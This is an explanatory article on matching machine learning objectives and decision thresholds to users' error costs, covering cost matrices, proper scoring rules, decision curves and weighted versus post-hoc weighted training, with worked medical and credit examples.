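# Matching a learned system's objective to its users' error costs and preferences

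## What an error costs and what a model is trained to minimise

Machine learning builds software from examples instead of hand-written rules. Spam filters, programs that read X-rays and chatbots are all built this way, and all of them make mistakes. Their users mind some mistakes more than others. A spam filter that lets an advertisement through wastes a second or two of the user's time, while one that hides a job offer may make them miss out on the job. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose will find "I don't know" a nuisance, but a made-up dose can put them in hospital.

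Training adjusts a system to make some number as small or as large as possible. Anything the number leaves out can affect the result only by luck, so training does not account for these differences automatically. Users' costs can fail to shape what the system does for three reasons. First, the number may not include them. Second, the costs may be unknown or measured wrongly. Third, the cost of an error depends on what happens afterwards: whether anyone notices, how soon, and what it takes to fix the error.

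### From examples to a decision

In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) describe an engineer who builds a system to advise doctors about pneumonia. The engineer starts with a set of chest X-rays, each labelled with the true diagnosis. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which takes the pixels of an X-ray and outputs a probability of pneumonia. The training objective, or loss, scores those probabilities against the labels. Training repeatedly computes the loss on some examples and nudges each adjustable number in the direction that reduces it, a procedure called gradient descent.

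The finished model might give a new X-ray a probability of 0.12. To turn that number into a yes-or-no choice, such as "treat" or "send home", a system usually applies a decision threshold, a probability above which it acts. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a guide to the widely used software library scikit-learn, uses a weather forecast to distinguish estimating the chance of rain from deciding whether to take an umbrella. The library's default threshold is 0.5. The guide calls such defaults "most certainly not ideal for most use cases", and the best threshold in its insurance example was about 0.02.

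So the designer can bring the users' costs in at two places, the loss or the threshold. Plenty of systems have them in neither.

### Two models with the same accuracy

A false positive reports something that is absent, and a false negative misses something that is present. *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) gives the example of airport screening, where a false positive means searching an innocent passenger and a false negative means letting a bomb onto the plane.

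In a hypothetical example, two models screen the same 1,000 patients, of whom 50 are ill. Model A misses 10 of the ill patients and raises 40 false alarms. Model B misses 40 and raises 10. A confusion matrix tabulates such counts by true state and system decision. A cost matrix has the same layout but gives the cost of each decision in each true state. In this example, a miss costs 20, a false alarm costs 1, and correct decisions cost nothing.

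| | Cost of each | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, flagged | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| Ill, missed (false negative) | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Healthy, flagged (false positive) | 1 | 40 | 10 |
| Healthy, left alone | 0 | 910 | 940 |
| Accuracy | | 95% | 95% |
| Total cost | | 240 | 810 |

Both models are right about 950 patients, so they are equally accurate, but A's errors cost 10 × 20 + 40 × 1 = 240 and B's cost 40 × 20 + 10 × 1 = 810. A model that flags nobody is also 95% accurate and costs 1,000. One that flags everybody is 5% accurate and costs 950, not much more than model B. Ling and Sheng note that most traditional classifiers, given data in which one class is rare, will probably put every case in the common class. That would often be right if all errors cost the same.

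The choice between A and B depends on the cost ratio, which is how many times worse one kind of error is than the other. At a ratio of 1, both models have a total cost of 50. If a miss is worse than a false alarm by any margin, A has the lower total cost. B has the lower cost when a false alarm is worse, as when an alarm leads straight to risky surgery and the illness is mild.

The same arithmetic works for a single patient. The expected cost of a decision is the sum of its costs in each possible true state, weighted by the probability of that state. For a patient with a 10% chance of being ill, not flagging them has an expected cost of 0.10 × 20 = 2, and flagging them has an expected cost of 0.90 × 1 = 0.9. The system should therefore flag the patient, even though they are nine times as likely to be healthy as ill. With these costs, flagging has the lower expected cost whenever the probability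 of illness is above 1 in 21, a little under 5%. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) made it a general principle that a system should predict the class with the lowest expected cost, even when another class is more probable.

Elkan's example of a bank deciding whether to approve a credit card payment shows that the best decision can depend on the size of the payment as well as the probability of fraud. In his illustrative table, the bank earns 2% of a legitimate payment that it approves and loses the whole amount of a fraudulent one. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 in annoyance. If a $1,000 payment has a 5% chance of being fraudulent, approving it loses the bank $31 on average and refusing it loses $18, so the bank should refuse it even though it is 95% likely to be legitimate. For a $100 payment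 with the same chance of fraud, approving loses about $3 on average and refusing still loses $18, so the bank should approve it.

### What the training number contains

Designers mostly don't train models on accuracy, because a tiny change to a model's parameters usually changes no decisions, so gradient descent can't tell which way to adjust them. As Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, practitioners generally train on smoother quantities such as squared error and log loss. Squared error is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened, so a confident mistake incurs a large penalty.

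Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that each is lowest on average when the model reports the true probability. If the true chance of rain is 70%, a forecaster who states 70% has an average squared error of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for stating 50% and 0.30 for stating 100%. Some reasonable-looking losses lack this property. If the loss is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, stating 70% averages 0.42 and stating 100% averages 0.30, so the forecaster scores better by exaggerating.

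Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated model gives cases a 70% probability, about 70% of them turn out true. A good model must also distinguish likely cases from unlikely ones. If 50 of the 1,000 patients are ill, a model that gives every patient a 5% chance of illness is perfectly calibrated, but it does not help identify which patients are ill.

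Standard training objectives of this kind contain no information about how harmful a missed illness is. This is not necessarily a fault, since someone can still combine calibrated probabilities with a cost matrix at decision time. Problems arise when people leave the threshold at 0.5 instead, or choose between trained models by accuracy. Flores and colleagues show that accuracy amounts to a cost matrix in which both errors have the same cost. In criminal sentencing, that would equate wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release.

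Researchers often evaluate classifiers with measures that ignore users' error costs. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Of the papers with a yes-or-no classifier, 55.8% at ICML, a general machine learning conference, used accuracy, as did 61.3% at FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability, and 33.6% at CHIL, a health conference. The most common measure at CHIL, used in 78.8% of these papers, was AUC-ROC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones and also ignores users' costs. The researchers checked only a handful of the papers by hand, so the percentages are approximate. The survey also covers how researchers report results, not how hospitals or banks set thresholds.

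### Whose costs, and who measured them

"The cost of an error" is ambiguous because different people can bear that cost. Autor and colleagues allow that the engineer's preferences could represent those of the doctors who take the advice, the hospital that bought the system, or the software company that employs the engineer. These parties need separate names. The user relies on the system's output, as the doctor does here. The designer chooses the loss function. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to work and pays for it, here the hospital. Third parties neither build nor run the system but may bear the cost of its errors, and the most important of them here is the patient.

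The EU's AI Act, whose definitions Germany's Bundesnetzagentur lists on its website, defines two roles, provider and deployer. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. Neither term covers the cardholder or the patient.

Elkan's $20 for a refused payment is what an annoyed customer costs the bank. A customer whose card is refused at a hotel at midnight might name a different figure, but the bank's table would not include it. Patients also differ in how they weigh errors. In prostate cancer screening, a missed cancer may kill, and a false alarm may lead to needless treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. Flores and colleagues object that a single fixed ratio between these two harms ignores the differences among patients.

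Even when only one party's costs matter, they can be specified wrongly. Elkan examined the cost matrix supplied with the German credit dataset, a standard test set of loan applicants. The matrix assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to the two correct decisions. But refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same money whoever the applicant was, so the two entries for refusal should be equal. Elkan compares two groups of four applicants. In the first, the bank lends to one applicant who repays and one who defaults, and refuses one who would have repaid and one who would have defaulted. It gains 1 on the good loan and loses 5 on the bad one, so it ends up 4 down. In the second, all four applicants receive loans and repay them, so the bank ends up 4 up. The difference is 8, but the matrix gives total costs of 6 and 0, a difference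 of 6. The matrix includes the missed profit from refusing a good applicant as a cost but omits the profit from a repaid loan as a gain.

The mistake does not change the lending decisions. Ling and Sheng show that adding a constant to a whole column of a cost matrix (the costs of every decision for one true state) never changes which decision is cheapest, and the German matrix differs from a correct one by such a constant. The mistake does distort total costs, which matters when comparing them between two groups of applicants, for example. Wrong figures for the 5 or the 1 would be more serious, because those figures affect who gets a loan.

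### What happens after the error

A cost matrix with one fixed cost per cell treats every miss as equally costly. Turney's *Types of Cost in Inductive Concept Learning* lists the ways this assumption fails. The cost of missing a fraud depends on the sum involved. A wrong diagnosis may do more harm to an elderly patient. A factory alarm is useful only if it leaves time for an adequate response, and a second alarm about the same fault is less useful than the first. Someone who wants just one document on a topic loses nothing when a search misses a relevant one, as long as it finds another.

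The chance of recovering from an error also affects its cost. Suppose that, among the same 1,000 patients, nine out of ten missed patients return a week later, still in good time, at a cost of 1 each, while the tenth bears the full 20. The average miss now costs 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9. This average, which includes the chance and cost of recovery, is the effective error cost. Model A's total falls from 240 to 69 and model B's from 810 to 126, so A's lead shrinks from 570 to 57 although neither model has changed. A clinic might reasonably choose B for some other reason, such as price, but only if it has a good recall system.

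### How the subject developed

The idea of weighting errors by their seriousness is older than most of machine learning. In 1957 C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, was working on machines to read characters printed in magnetic ink on business documents such as cheques. His paper that year used Abraham Wald's statistical decision theory to give a weight to every possible outcome, because reading a four as an asterisk may be less serious than reading it as a nine. An asterisk in a sum of money is easier to spot as a mistake than a wrong digit. The machine could also reject a doubtful character, an outcome weighted between a correct reading and a mistake. Rejected characters went to a second scan or a human inspector, so the theory included error handling from early on. Chow's 1970 sequel worked out how many errors such rejections prevent. Agrawala (1977) reprinted both papers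 in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*.

Much of the later work on learning algorithms dropped the weights. Tom Dietterich, Foster Provost, Peter Turney and Dragos Margineantu organised a workshop on cost-sensitive learning at Stanford in the summer of 2000. In their call for papers, *ICML-2000 Workshop on Cost-Sensitive Learning*, which Margineantu (2000) sent out, they complained that existing algorithms were designed only to minimise the number of errors, and they asked especially for accounts of the costs that arise in industry. Turney wrote his catalogue for this workshop, and he opens it by remarking that most of the machine learning literature ignored every type of cost. A workshop at that year's AAAI conference covered data in which one class is rare, and KDnuggets (2003) described it as the first venue to address that problem explicitly. The two problems often occur together because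 missing a rare case tends to be the more costly error.

Elkan's 2001 paper gave the standard account of the cost matrix. In the same year, Zadrozny and Elkan addressed the harder case where a system must estimate both the probability and the cost for each new example. Elkan (2001) offered that work in reply to a practitioner's question in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare*.

A cost matrix needs a short list of possible decisions and a short list of true states. It does not suit language models, because a paragraph of advice can be wrong, rude, evasive or too long in more ways than anyone could put in a table. From 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed an alternative in which people compare pairs of outputs, a reward model is trained on their choices, and further training raises the score the reward model gives. A single comparison shows which output somebody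 preferred, but not how much worse the other one was, so it does not distinguish a slightly clumsy answer from a dangerous one.

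## Turning error costs into decisions and scores

Where the possible decisions and true states are few, a cost matrix and a probability determine the best decision exactly. The simplest case is a yes-or-no choice in which correct decisions cost nothing. Let p be the probability that a case is positive, for example that a patient is ill. If the system acts, it makes a mistake only when the patient is healthy, so acting costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average, where C_FP is the cost of a false positive. If it does not act, it makes a mistake only when the patient is ill, which costs p × C_FN on average, where C_FN is the cost of a false negative. Acting is cheaper when

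(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Adding p × C_FP to both sides and dividing by C_FP + C_FN gives

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The right-hand side is the best decision threshold. When the two errors are equally costly, it is 0.5. In Autor and colleagues' pneumonia example, a missed case is 99 times as costly as a false alarm, so the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99) = 0.01.

The formula also gives the cost ratio implied by a threshold. A threshold of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, so a doctor who acts at 10% but no lower is treating a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) describe a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. This implies a threshold of 10%, even if the doctor has never thought about cost ratios.

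### Four costs, one number

Correct decisions often cost something too, because even a patient who needs a drug has to put up with its side effects. With C_TP for the cost of acting on a positive case and C_TN for the cost of leaving a negative one alone, the same algebra gives a threshold of

(C_FP − C_TN) / (C_FP − C_TN + C_FN − C_TP)

The threshold depends on only two differences: the extra cost of the wrong decision when the case is negative, and the extra cost when it is positive. Doubling both leaves the threshold unchanged, so only their ratio matters. As Elkan puts it, a two-by-two cost matrix has one degree of freedom for making decisions. He also requires both differences to be above zero. If a false alarm costs no more than leaving a healthy patient alone, but a miss is still worse than a correct alarm, the best policy is to flag everyone, which requires no model.

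An example from Vickers and colleagues uses all four entries. A preventive drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth, and 1% of the people who take it suffer a side effect as bad as a heart attack. If a heart attack has a cost of 1, the cost of not treating is 1 for a patient who would have an attack and 0 for a patient who would not. The cost of treating a patient who would not have an attack is 0.01, from side effects. For a patient who would, it is 0.01 plus the 0.9 of an attack that the drug fails to prevent, or 0.91. Treatment therefore adds 0.01 to the cost for a patient who doesn't need it and saves 0.09 for one who does, so the threshold is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.09) = 10%. If the drug prevented a fifth of attacks instead of a tenth, the threshold would fall to 5%. Thresholds therefore depend on how well the treatment works as well as on how people feel about errors.

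### Several states, and costs that vary by case

With more than two states or decisions, the system has to calculate the expected cost of each decision and choose the one with the lowest, because there is no single threshold. Suppose a patient has chest pain, and the hospital can send them home, keep them on a ward or operate. A model gives a 70% chance that the cause is harmless, 25% that it is moderate and 5% that it is severe. The costs in this example are invented.

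| | Harmless (70%) | Moderate (25%) | Severe (5%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send home | 0 | 10 | 100 | 7.5 |
| Keep on ward | 3 | 0 | 20 | 3.1 |
| Operate | 30 | 20 | 0 | 26 |

The ward is the best choice. Such a table is much harder to fill in than a two-by-two one. Adding a constant to a column or rescaling the whole table changes no decision, so the nine entries reduce to five independent numbers, but someone still has to supply those five, whereas a two-by-two table requires only one.

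Costs can also differ from case to case, as in Elkan's example of card fraud. His figures lead to a formula for the threshold. For a payment of x dollars, refusing is the better choice when the probability of fraud exceeds

(20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x)

The threshold is about 40% for a $10 payment, 15% for $100 and 3.8% for $1,000. It never falls below about 2%, even for very large payments, because the bank's profit on legitimate payments also grows with the amount. One model can handle all these payments if it outputs probabilities. A model that outputs only "fraud" or "legitimate" has a single built-in threshold, which will be wrong for most amounts.

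A bank knows the size of a payment before it decides. When the amount at stake is uncertain, the designer needs a second model to estimate it, and errors in that estimate move the threshold.

### Where the rule breaks

The derivation relies on p being the true probability. Suppose a miss costs 9 and a false alarm costs 1, so the threshold is 10%, but the model doubles every risk. The system flags a patient with a predicted risk of 16%, whose true risk is 8%. Flagging them has an expected cost of 0.92 × 1 = 0.92, while not flagging them would have an expected cost of 0.08 × 9 = 0.72. The system makes the same mistake with every patient whose predicted risk is between 10% and 20%, and decides correctly about everyone else.

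A designer can fix this either by recalibrating the model, which here means halving its outputs, or by keeping the outputs and moving the cut-off to 20%. The designer can find that cut-off without knowing what is wrong with the probabilities, by trying many values on labelled data and keeping the one with the lowest total error cost. Ling and Sheng point out that this needs only an accurate ranking of cases. Elkan recommends something similar for naive Bayes, a simple kind of classifier whose probabilities tend to be too close to 0 or 1 but whose ranking is usually about right. A cut-off found this way suits only one cost ratio, so the designer has to search again when the ratio changes, whereas recalibrated probabilities work for any ratio. Both methods need a lot of data when the cut-off is very low. With 1,000 similar patients, for example, telling a true risk of 0.5% from one of 1.5%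 means telling 5 cases from 15.

The rule also treats each case separately, but an intensive care unit with ten free beds cannot. If fourteen patients are above the threshold, the unit has to choose the ten who would benefit most from a bed, so the cut-off depends on who else is ill that night. When all patients have the same error costs, these are the ten with the highest probabilities. When costs differ, the unit should rank patients by expected saving, p × C_FN − (1 − p) × C_FP. A patient with a 30% chance of a catastrophe may then rank above one with a 60% chance of a mild setback.

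People may know the costs only roughly. If a miss is between 5 and 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is between 4.8% and 16.7%. The right decision is still clear for every patient whose predicted risk is outside that range, and the hospital can count the patients inside it before spending time on a better estimate.

For patients inside the band, it matters why the ratio is uncertain. If one person is unsure of the ratio, they should average the costs, not the thresholds. If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss is equally likely to cost 5 or 20, the average miss costs 12.5 and the threshold is 7.4%. Averaging the two thresholds would give 10.7%. If two people disagree about the ratio, averaging their costs produces a threshold that matches neither person's costs.

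### Net benefit and decision curves

The same costs can also be used to score a whole model. The most direct score is the expected cost per case, which is the total cost used earlier to compare models A and B, divided by the number of patients. But somebody has to supply the costs, and two hospitals may supply different ones.

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed a way to show the results for many cost ratios at once, using only the data on which researchers test the model. They took the threshold at which a patient would opt for treatment as a statement of how that patient weighs the two errors. For a threshold t and n patients,

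net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

The factor t / (1 − t) is the cost of a false alarm when a missed case costs 1. On this scale, net benefit is therefore the share of patients who are ill minus the expected cost per patient.

Vickers and colleagues describe a hypothetical test for men who might have high-grade prostate cancer. One man in ten has it, and the test detects 40% of the cancers and correctly clears 90% of the other men. Among 1,000 men, it finds 40 of the 100 cancers and raises 90 false alarms. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit is 0.040 − 0.090 × 1/9 = 0.030. The test is worth as much as finding 30 cancers per 1,000 men without a single needless biopsy. The comparison with doing without the test depends on the threshold:

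| Threshold | Cost ratio, miss to false alarm | Use the test | Biopsy everyone | Biopsy no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 to 1 | 0.035 | 0.053 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 to 1 | 0.030 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 to 1 | 0.018 | −0.125 | 0 |

A man who would want a biopsy at a 5% risk should have one without taking the test first. The test is the best option at thresholds between about 7% and about 31%, and above that range it is better to biopsy no one. A decision curve plots the net benefit of each option against the threshold. Vickers and colleagues warn against the common mistake of finding the range in which a model does well and then telling patients to use a threshold from that range. The threshold has to come from the error costs, and the curve can then help to choose a model.

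Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023), in another paper called *Decision curve analysis*, argue that a hospital should choose the option with the higher estimated net benefit even if the difference is not statistically significant, because doctors have to treat patients in the meantime. In their hypothetical study of 600 patients, a model has a net benefit of 0.1674 at a 10% threshold and biopsying everyone has 0.1574. The difference is equivalent to 9 fewer biopsies per 100 patients, but it is not quite statistically significant. At a 5% threshold, even a study of 250,000 patients would have little chance of reaching significance.

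This is persuasive when the model costs nothing to use. When it requires a blood test or an expensive computer system, a tiny estimated gain is a poor reason to adopt it. Vickers and Elkin's method can allow for this by subtracting a "test harm". Someone who would give a perfect test to at most 50 men to find one cancer subtracts 1/50, or 0.02, which is two thirds of the 0.030 above.

### Cost curves

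Machine learning researchers separately developed a similar plot, the cost curve. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) compare the two in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*. The horizontal axis is the same, because C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN) is the threshold. In the version they study, the vertical axis is the expected cost per case when C_FP and C_FN add up to 2, so lower is better.

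A model with a fixed cut-off appears on this plot as a straight line. The prostate test's line rises from 0.12 at the left edge to 0.18 at the right. A model that outputs probabilities can have many cut-offs, each with its own line. The lowest points across these lines form a curve that shows the model's cost with the best cut-off for each cost ratio. A second curve, the Brier curve, shows the model's cost if users trust its probabilities and apply the formula for the threshold. The gap between the two curves is the cost added by miscalibration. In Millard and colleagues' simulated data, recalibration would make the model substantially more useful at thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6. They recommend adding the equivalent line to decision curves so that a hospital can see whether it needs a better model or only better probabilities from the one it has.

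At any one threshold, net benefit and the Brier curve favour the same model. Their averages over several thresholds can favour different models, because the two methods scale costs differently. Net benefit sets the cost of a miss at 1 at every threshold, while the Brier curve sets it at 1.9 at a threshold of 5% and 1 at 50%. Millard and colleagues find that neither convention is right in general. In prostate screening, younger men have lower thresholds partly because a missed cancer takes more years from them. A miss should therefore count for more at low thresholds, but not necessarily by exactly the amount the Brier curve implies.

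### Scoring rules as averages over users

The area under the Brier curve is the model's average squared error, or Brier score. The Brier score is therefore an average over error costs, even though its formula doesn't include them. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, build on a 1966 result to show that every proper scoring rule is also an average over costs.

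Suppose many users rely on the same model but have different thresholds, spread evenly between 0 and 1. A user with threshold c acts when the predicted risk is above c, and loses c for a false alarm and 1 − c for a miss. The model gives a 30% risk to a patient who turns out to be ill. Users with thresholds below 0.3 act and lose nothing, while the others do not act and each lose 1 − c. The average loss across all users is 0.7² / 2 = 0.245, which is half the squared error of 0.7² = 0.49.

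Log loss weights users' thresholds differently, giving each threshold c a weight of 1 / (c(1 − c)). A threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as a threshold of 50%, so log loss depends heavily on users for whom one error is far worse than the other. When nobody knows the costs precisely, Buja and colleagues suggest weights that peak near the thresholds of interest. Designers can also use such weights in training.

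Squared error, or the Brier score, in effect averages over a range of users, half of whom think a false alarm is worse than a miss. Few cancer doctors would agree, and Flores and colleagues recount a 2017 critique that rejected the Brier score for clinical use on these grounds. They propose averaging only over thresholds that someone might plausibly hold, and try this on models that predict breast cancer. Guidelines recommend the preventive drug tamoxifen above a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%, depending on the guideline. The lowest of these thresholds implies that a miss is 59 times as bad as needless treatment, and the highest implies that it is 32 times as bad.

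Flores and colleagues compared four models, one of them trained with an internal threshold of 2%. Over all thresholds, that model was the worst, with a squared error of 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. Between 1.66% and 3% it was the best, with a score about 18% lower than the rest. Moderate changes to the ends of the range did not alter the ranking. A much higher guideline threshold would, because the model's losses rise steeply at higher thresholds, so a hospital that chose it would have to watch for changes to the guideline.

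### What accuracy, F1 and AUC assume

Accuracy counts false positives and false negatives equally. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011) found in *Threshold Choice Methods* that if a system keeps the same cut-off whatever the costs, and every value of C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN) is equally likely, its expected cost equals its error rate. Accuracy is then a fair measure of a system that nobody will adjust. But a user who knows the costs and can move the cut-off has no reason to keep it fixed.

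The F1 score is popular for rare classes because it ignores true negatives, which would otherwise dominate the score. It equals twice the number of true positives divided by the number of flagged cases plus the number of positive cases. Flagging one more case with probability p adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the score only if p is more than half the current F1. The best threshold for F1 is therefore half the highest F1 the model can reach. For a good model with an F1 of 0.8, the threshold is 0.4, as if a miss were 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. For a poor model with an F1 of 0.2, it is 0.1, as if a miss were 9 times as bad. The implied cost ratio depends on the quality of the model, not on what the users want. It also never falls below 1, so F1 is unsuitable wherever false alarms are the worse error.

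The ROC curve plots the share of positive cases a model catches against the share of negative cases it wrongly flags, as the cut-off moves. The area under it, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted risk by 10 would not change the ranking, and therefore would not change AUC. But a man with a 40% risk of cancer would be told it was 4% and would decline a biopsy. In a comparison of two real prostate cancer models that the 2023 paper describes, the one with the higher AUC (0.67 against 0.61) was miscalibrated. At thresholds below 30%, neither model beat giving a biopsy to every man with a raised result on the standard blood test.

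Flores and colleagues repeat a more technical objection by the statistician David Hand. For calibrated models, AUC can also be written as an average over cost ratios, but the weights come from the model's own scores. AUC therefore weights the cost ratios differently for two models with different scores, even though the patients and their preferences are the same.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues wrote partly to defend AUC against Hand's criticism. They argue that a model has no expected cost until someone decides how to set its threshold, and that different ways of setting it call for different measures. As an example, they compare a naive Bayes model with a decision tree, averaging over all cost ratios in the same way each time.

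| | Naive Bayes | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| AUC (higher is better) | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Expected cost, threshold always 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Expected cost, threshold from the formula | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| Expected cost, share flagged set by the costs | 0.188 | 0.248 |

The tree is better for users who rely on the probabilities, but Naive Bayes is better for those who use only the ranking, and used that way it has the lowest cost in the table. In that last row, expected cost depends directly on AUC, so choosing by AUC gives the right model.

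But the rule behind the last row is odd. If misses account for 90% of the combined cost of the two errors, it flags 90% of cases. A clinic that thought both errors equally bad would flag half of its patients, even if only 5% were ill. The defence of AUC is stronger when capacity decides how many cases to flag and nobody knows the capacity in advance. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show that AUC also measures expected cost when every share of flagged cases is equally likely, and Flores and colleagues accept its use where places are limited, as with intensive care beds.

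Researchers disagree about how common such limits are. Flores and colleagues believe that in most real uses each decision is independent of the others and the threshold is uncertain, which calls for a proper scoring rule. Fewer than 15% of the papers in their survey reported one. They did not count how many working systems have a quota, so "most" is their judgement. A designer can settle the question for a particular system by asking whether flagging one person ever means turning another away.

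## Putting costs into training or applying them afterwards

Weighted training puts users' error costs into the loss, while weighting after training applies them to the model's probabilities, usually through the decision threshold. Autor and colleagues found that weighted training can produce worse predictions, even when measured by the weighted loss, although it lets users' costs influence everything the model learns.

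### How weighted training works

The simplest method is to multiply the loss on each training example by a weight for its true class. With log loss, a patient to whom the model assigns probability p of being ill adds −w1 × log p to the total loss if they are ill and −w0 × log(1 − p) if they are healthy. If w1 is 99 and w0 is 1, each ill patient's contribution to the gradient is 99 times as large as it would be without weights.

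Resampling changes the data instead of the loss. The designer can include each ill patient 99 times, or keep only one in every 99 healthy patients. Copying makes training slower, and discarding healthy patients loses information about what healthy lungs look like. But resampling works with any learning algorithm, including one whose loss the designer cannot edit.

Designers also use weights when one class is rare, often choosing them so that the classes count equally. If 1% of patients are ill, the weights are 99 to 1, which treats a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. If 10% are ill, they are 9 to 1. A designer who balances the data for technical reasons and then uses a cut-off of 0.5 has therefore chosen a cost ratio, perhaps without noticing.

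One weight per class is too crude when some confusions are worse than others. Autor and colleagues define a more general utility-weighted loss, which gives partial credit for a label that is wrong but useful. The expected loss is lowest when the system reports a share for each label proportional to its expected utility. Suppose a patient has a 40% chance of being healthy, 35% of having infection A and 25% of having infection B, and the two infections need similar treatment. A correct label is worth 1, confusing the infections is worth 0.8, and any other mistake is worth 0. The expected utilities are 0.40 for "healthy", 0.35 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.55 for A and 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.53 for B. Dividing each by their sum gives shares of 27%, 37% and 36%. The system chooses A, although the patient is more likely to be healthy than to have A.

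### Same information, same decisions

With only two classes, it is easy to see what the weights do. If a patient's true probability of illness is q, stating p gives an average weighted loss of

−w1 × q × log p − w0 × (1 − q) × log(1 − p)

The slope of this expression is zero where w1 q / p = w0 (1 − q) / (1 − p), so the loss is lowest when the model reports

p = w1 q / (w1 q + w0 (1 − q))

Log loss with unequal class weights is not a proper scoring rule, because the prediction that minimises it differs from the true probability. If positive cases are weighted 99 times as heavily as negative ones, a model that minimises this loss reports a true probability of 1% as 50%. With the default cut-off of 0.5, the system then flags every patient whose true probability is above 1%, the threshold that the cost ratio requires.

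Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, shows that this holds for any cost ratio. The weighted report is above 0.5 exactly when q is above w0 / (w0 + w1). So if the weights are in the same ratio as the costs, weighted training leads to the same decisions as applying the costs afterwards. This assumes the model has the same information about each patient either way.

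A designer should put the costs into training or apply them afterwards, but not both. If a model trained with weights of 99 to 1 also gets a cut-off of 1%, the system flags everyone whose true probability is above about 1 in 10,000.

### Choosing and learning

In practice the loss affects what information the model has, because it guides every adjustment in training and so determines which features of an X-ray the model learns to use. Autor and colleagues therefore treat training as two tasks. Learning means telling patients apart, and choosing means turning what the model has learned about a patient into an output. A real network does not perform them as separate steps, but the distinction lets researchers ask what a loss rewards in each.

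The weighted loss rewards the right choices, but it hinders learning by making the model's reports more alike, as the table shows for weights of 99 to 1. The last column uses a formula from Gans's paper, with the weights scaled to average 1, to compare how much the weighted and unweighted losses fall when a model learns to split a group of patients into two groups with slightly different risks.

| True probability | Weighted report | Reward for separating similar patients (unweighted = 1) |
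|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 1.80 |
| 1% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 92% | 0.18 |
| 50% | 99% | 0.04 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.02 |

Patients with risks of 10% and 50% are very different to a doctor, but the model should report about 92% and 99% for them. Because these reports are so close, learning to tell the patients apart hardly reduces the loss. If the ill class had all the weight, the model could reach the lowest possible loss by reporting 100% for everyone, without learning anything.

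Below 1%, the weighted loss rewards distinctions more than the unweighted loss does. Autor and colleagues accept that weighted training might therefore work better on some tasks, such as those where the early stages of learning are very easy, but this would need to be tested.

### The X-ray and image experiments

Autor and colleagues trained a standard neural network on 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with one disease or with "no finding". They also took an image model pretrained on a large collection of pictures and trained it further on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, standard sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. In most tasks, they gave one class 99 times the weight of each of the others. In one X-ray task, they instead weighted each class by the inverse of its frequency.

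The researchers compared two versions of each model. They trained one on the weighted loss and the other on ordinary log loss, then converted the second version's probabilities into weighted reports with the formula above. They ran each version five times and scored both on the same weighted loss, for which lower is better. They also measured classification utility, which credits each correct label by the weight of its class, so higher is better. They scaled the weights so that a model that had learned only the class frequencies would start with the same loss under both methods.

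| Class with extra weight | Loss, weighted training | Loss, weighting afterwards | Utility, weighted training | Utility, weighting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration (abnormal lung tissue) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
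| All diseases, by inverse frequency | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Weighting after training gave a lower average loss than weighted training in all seven tasks. In every task except infiltration, its worst run beat the best run of weighted training. For pneumonia, its loss was 7% lower and its utility 6% higher.

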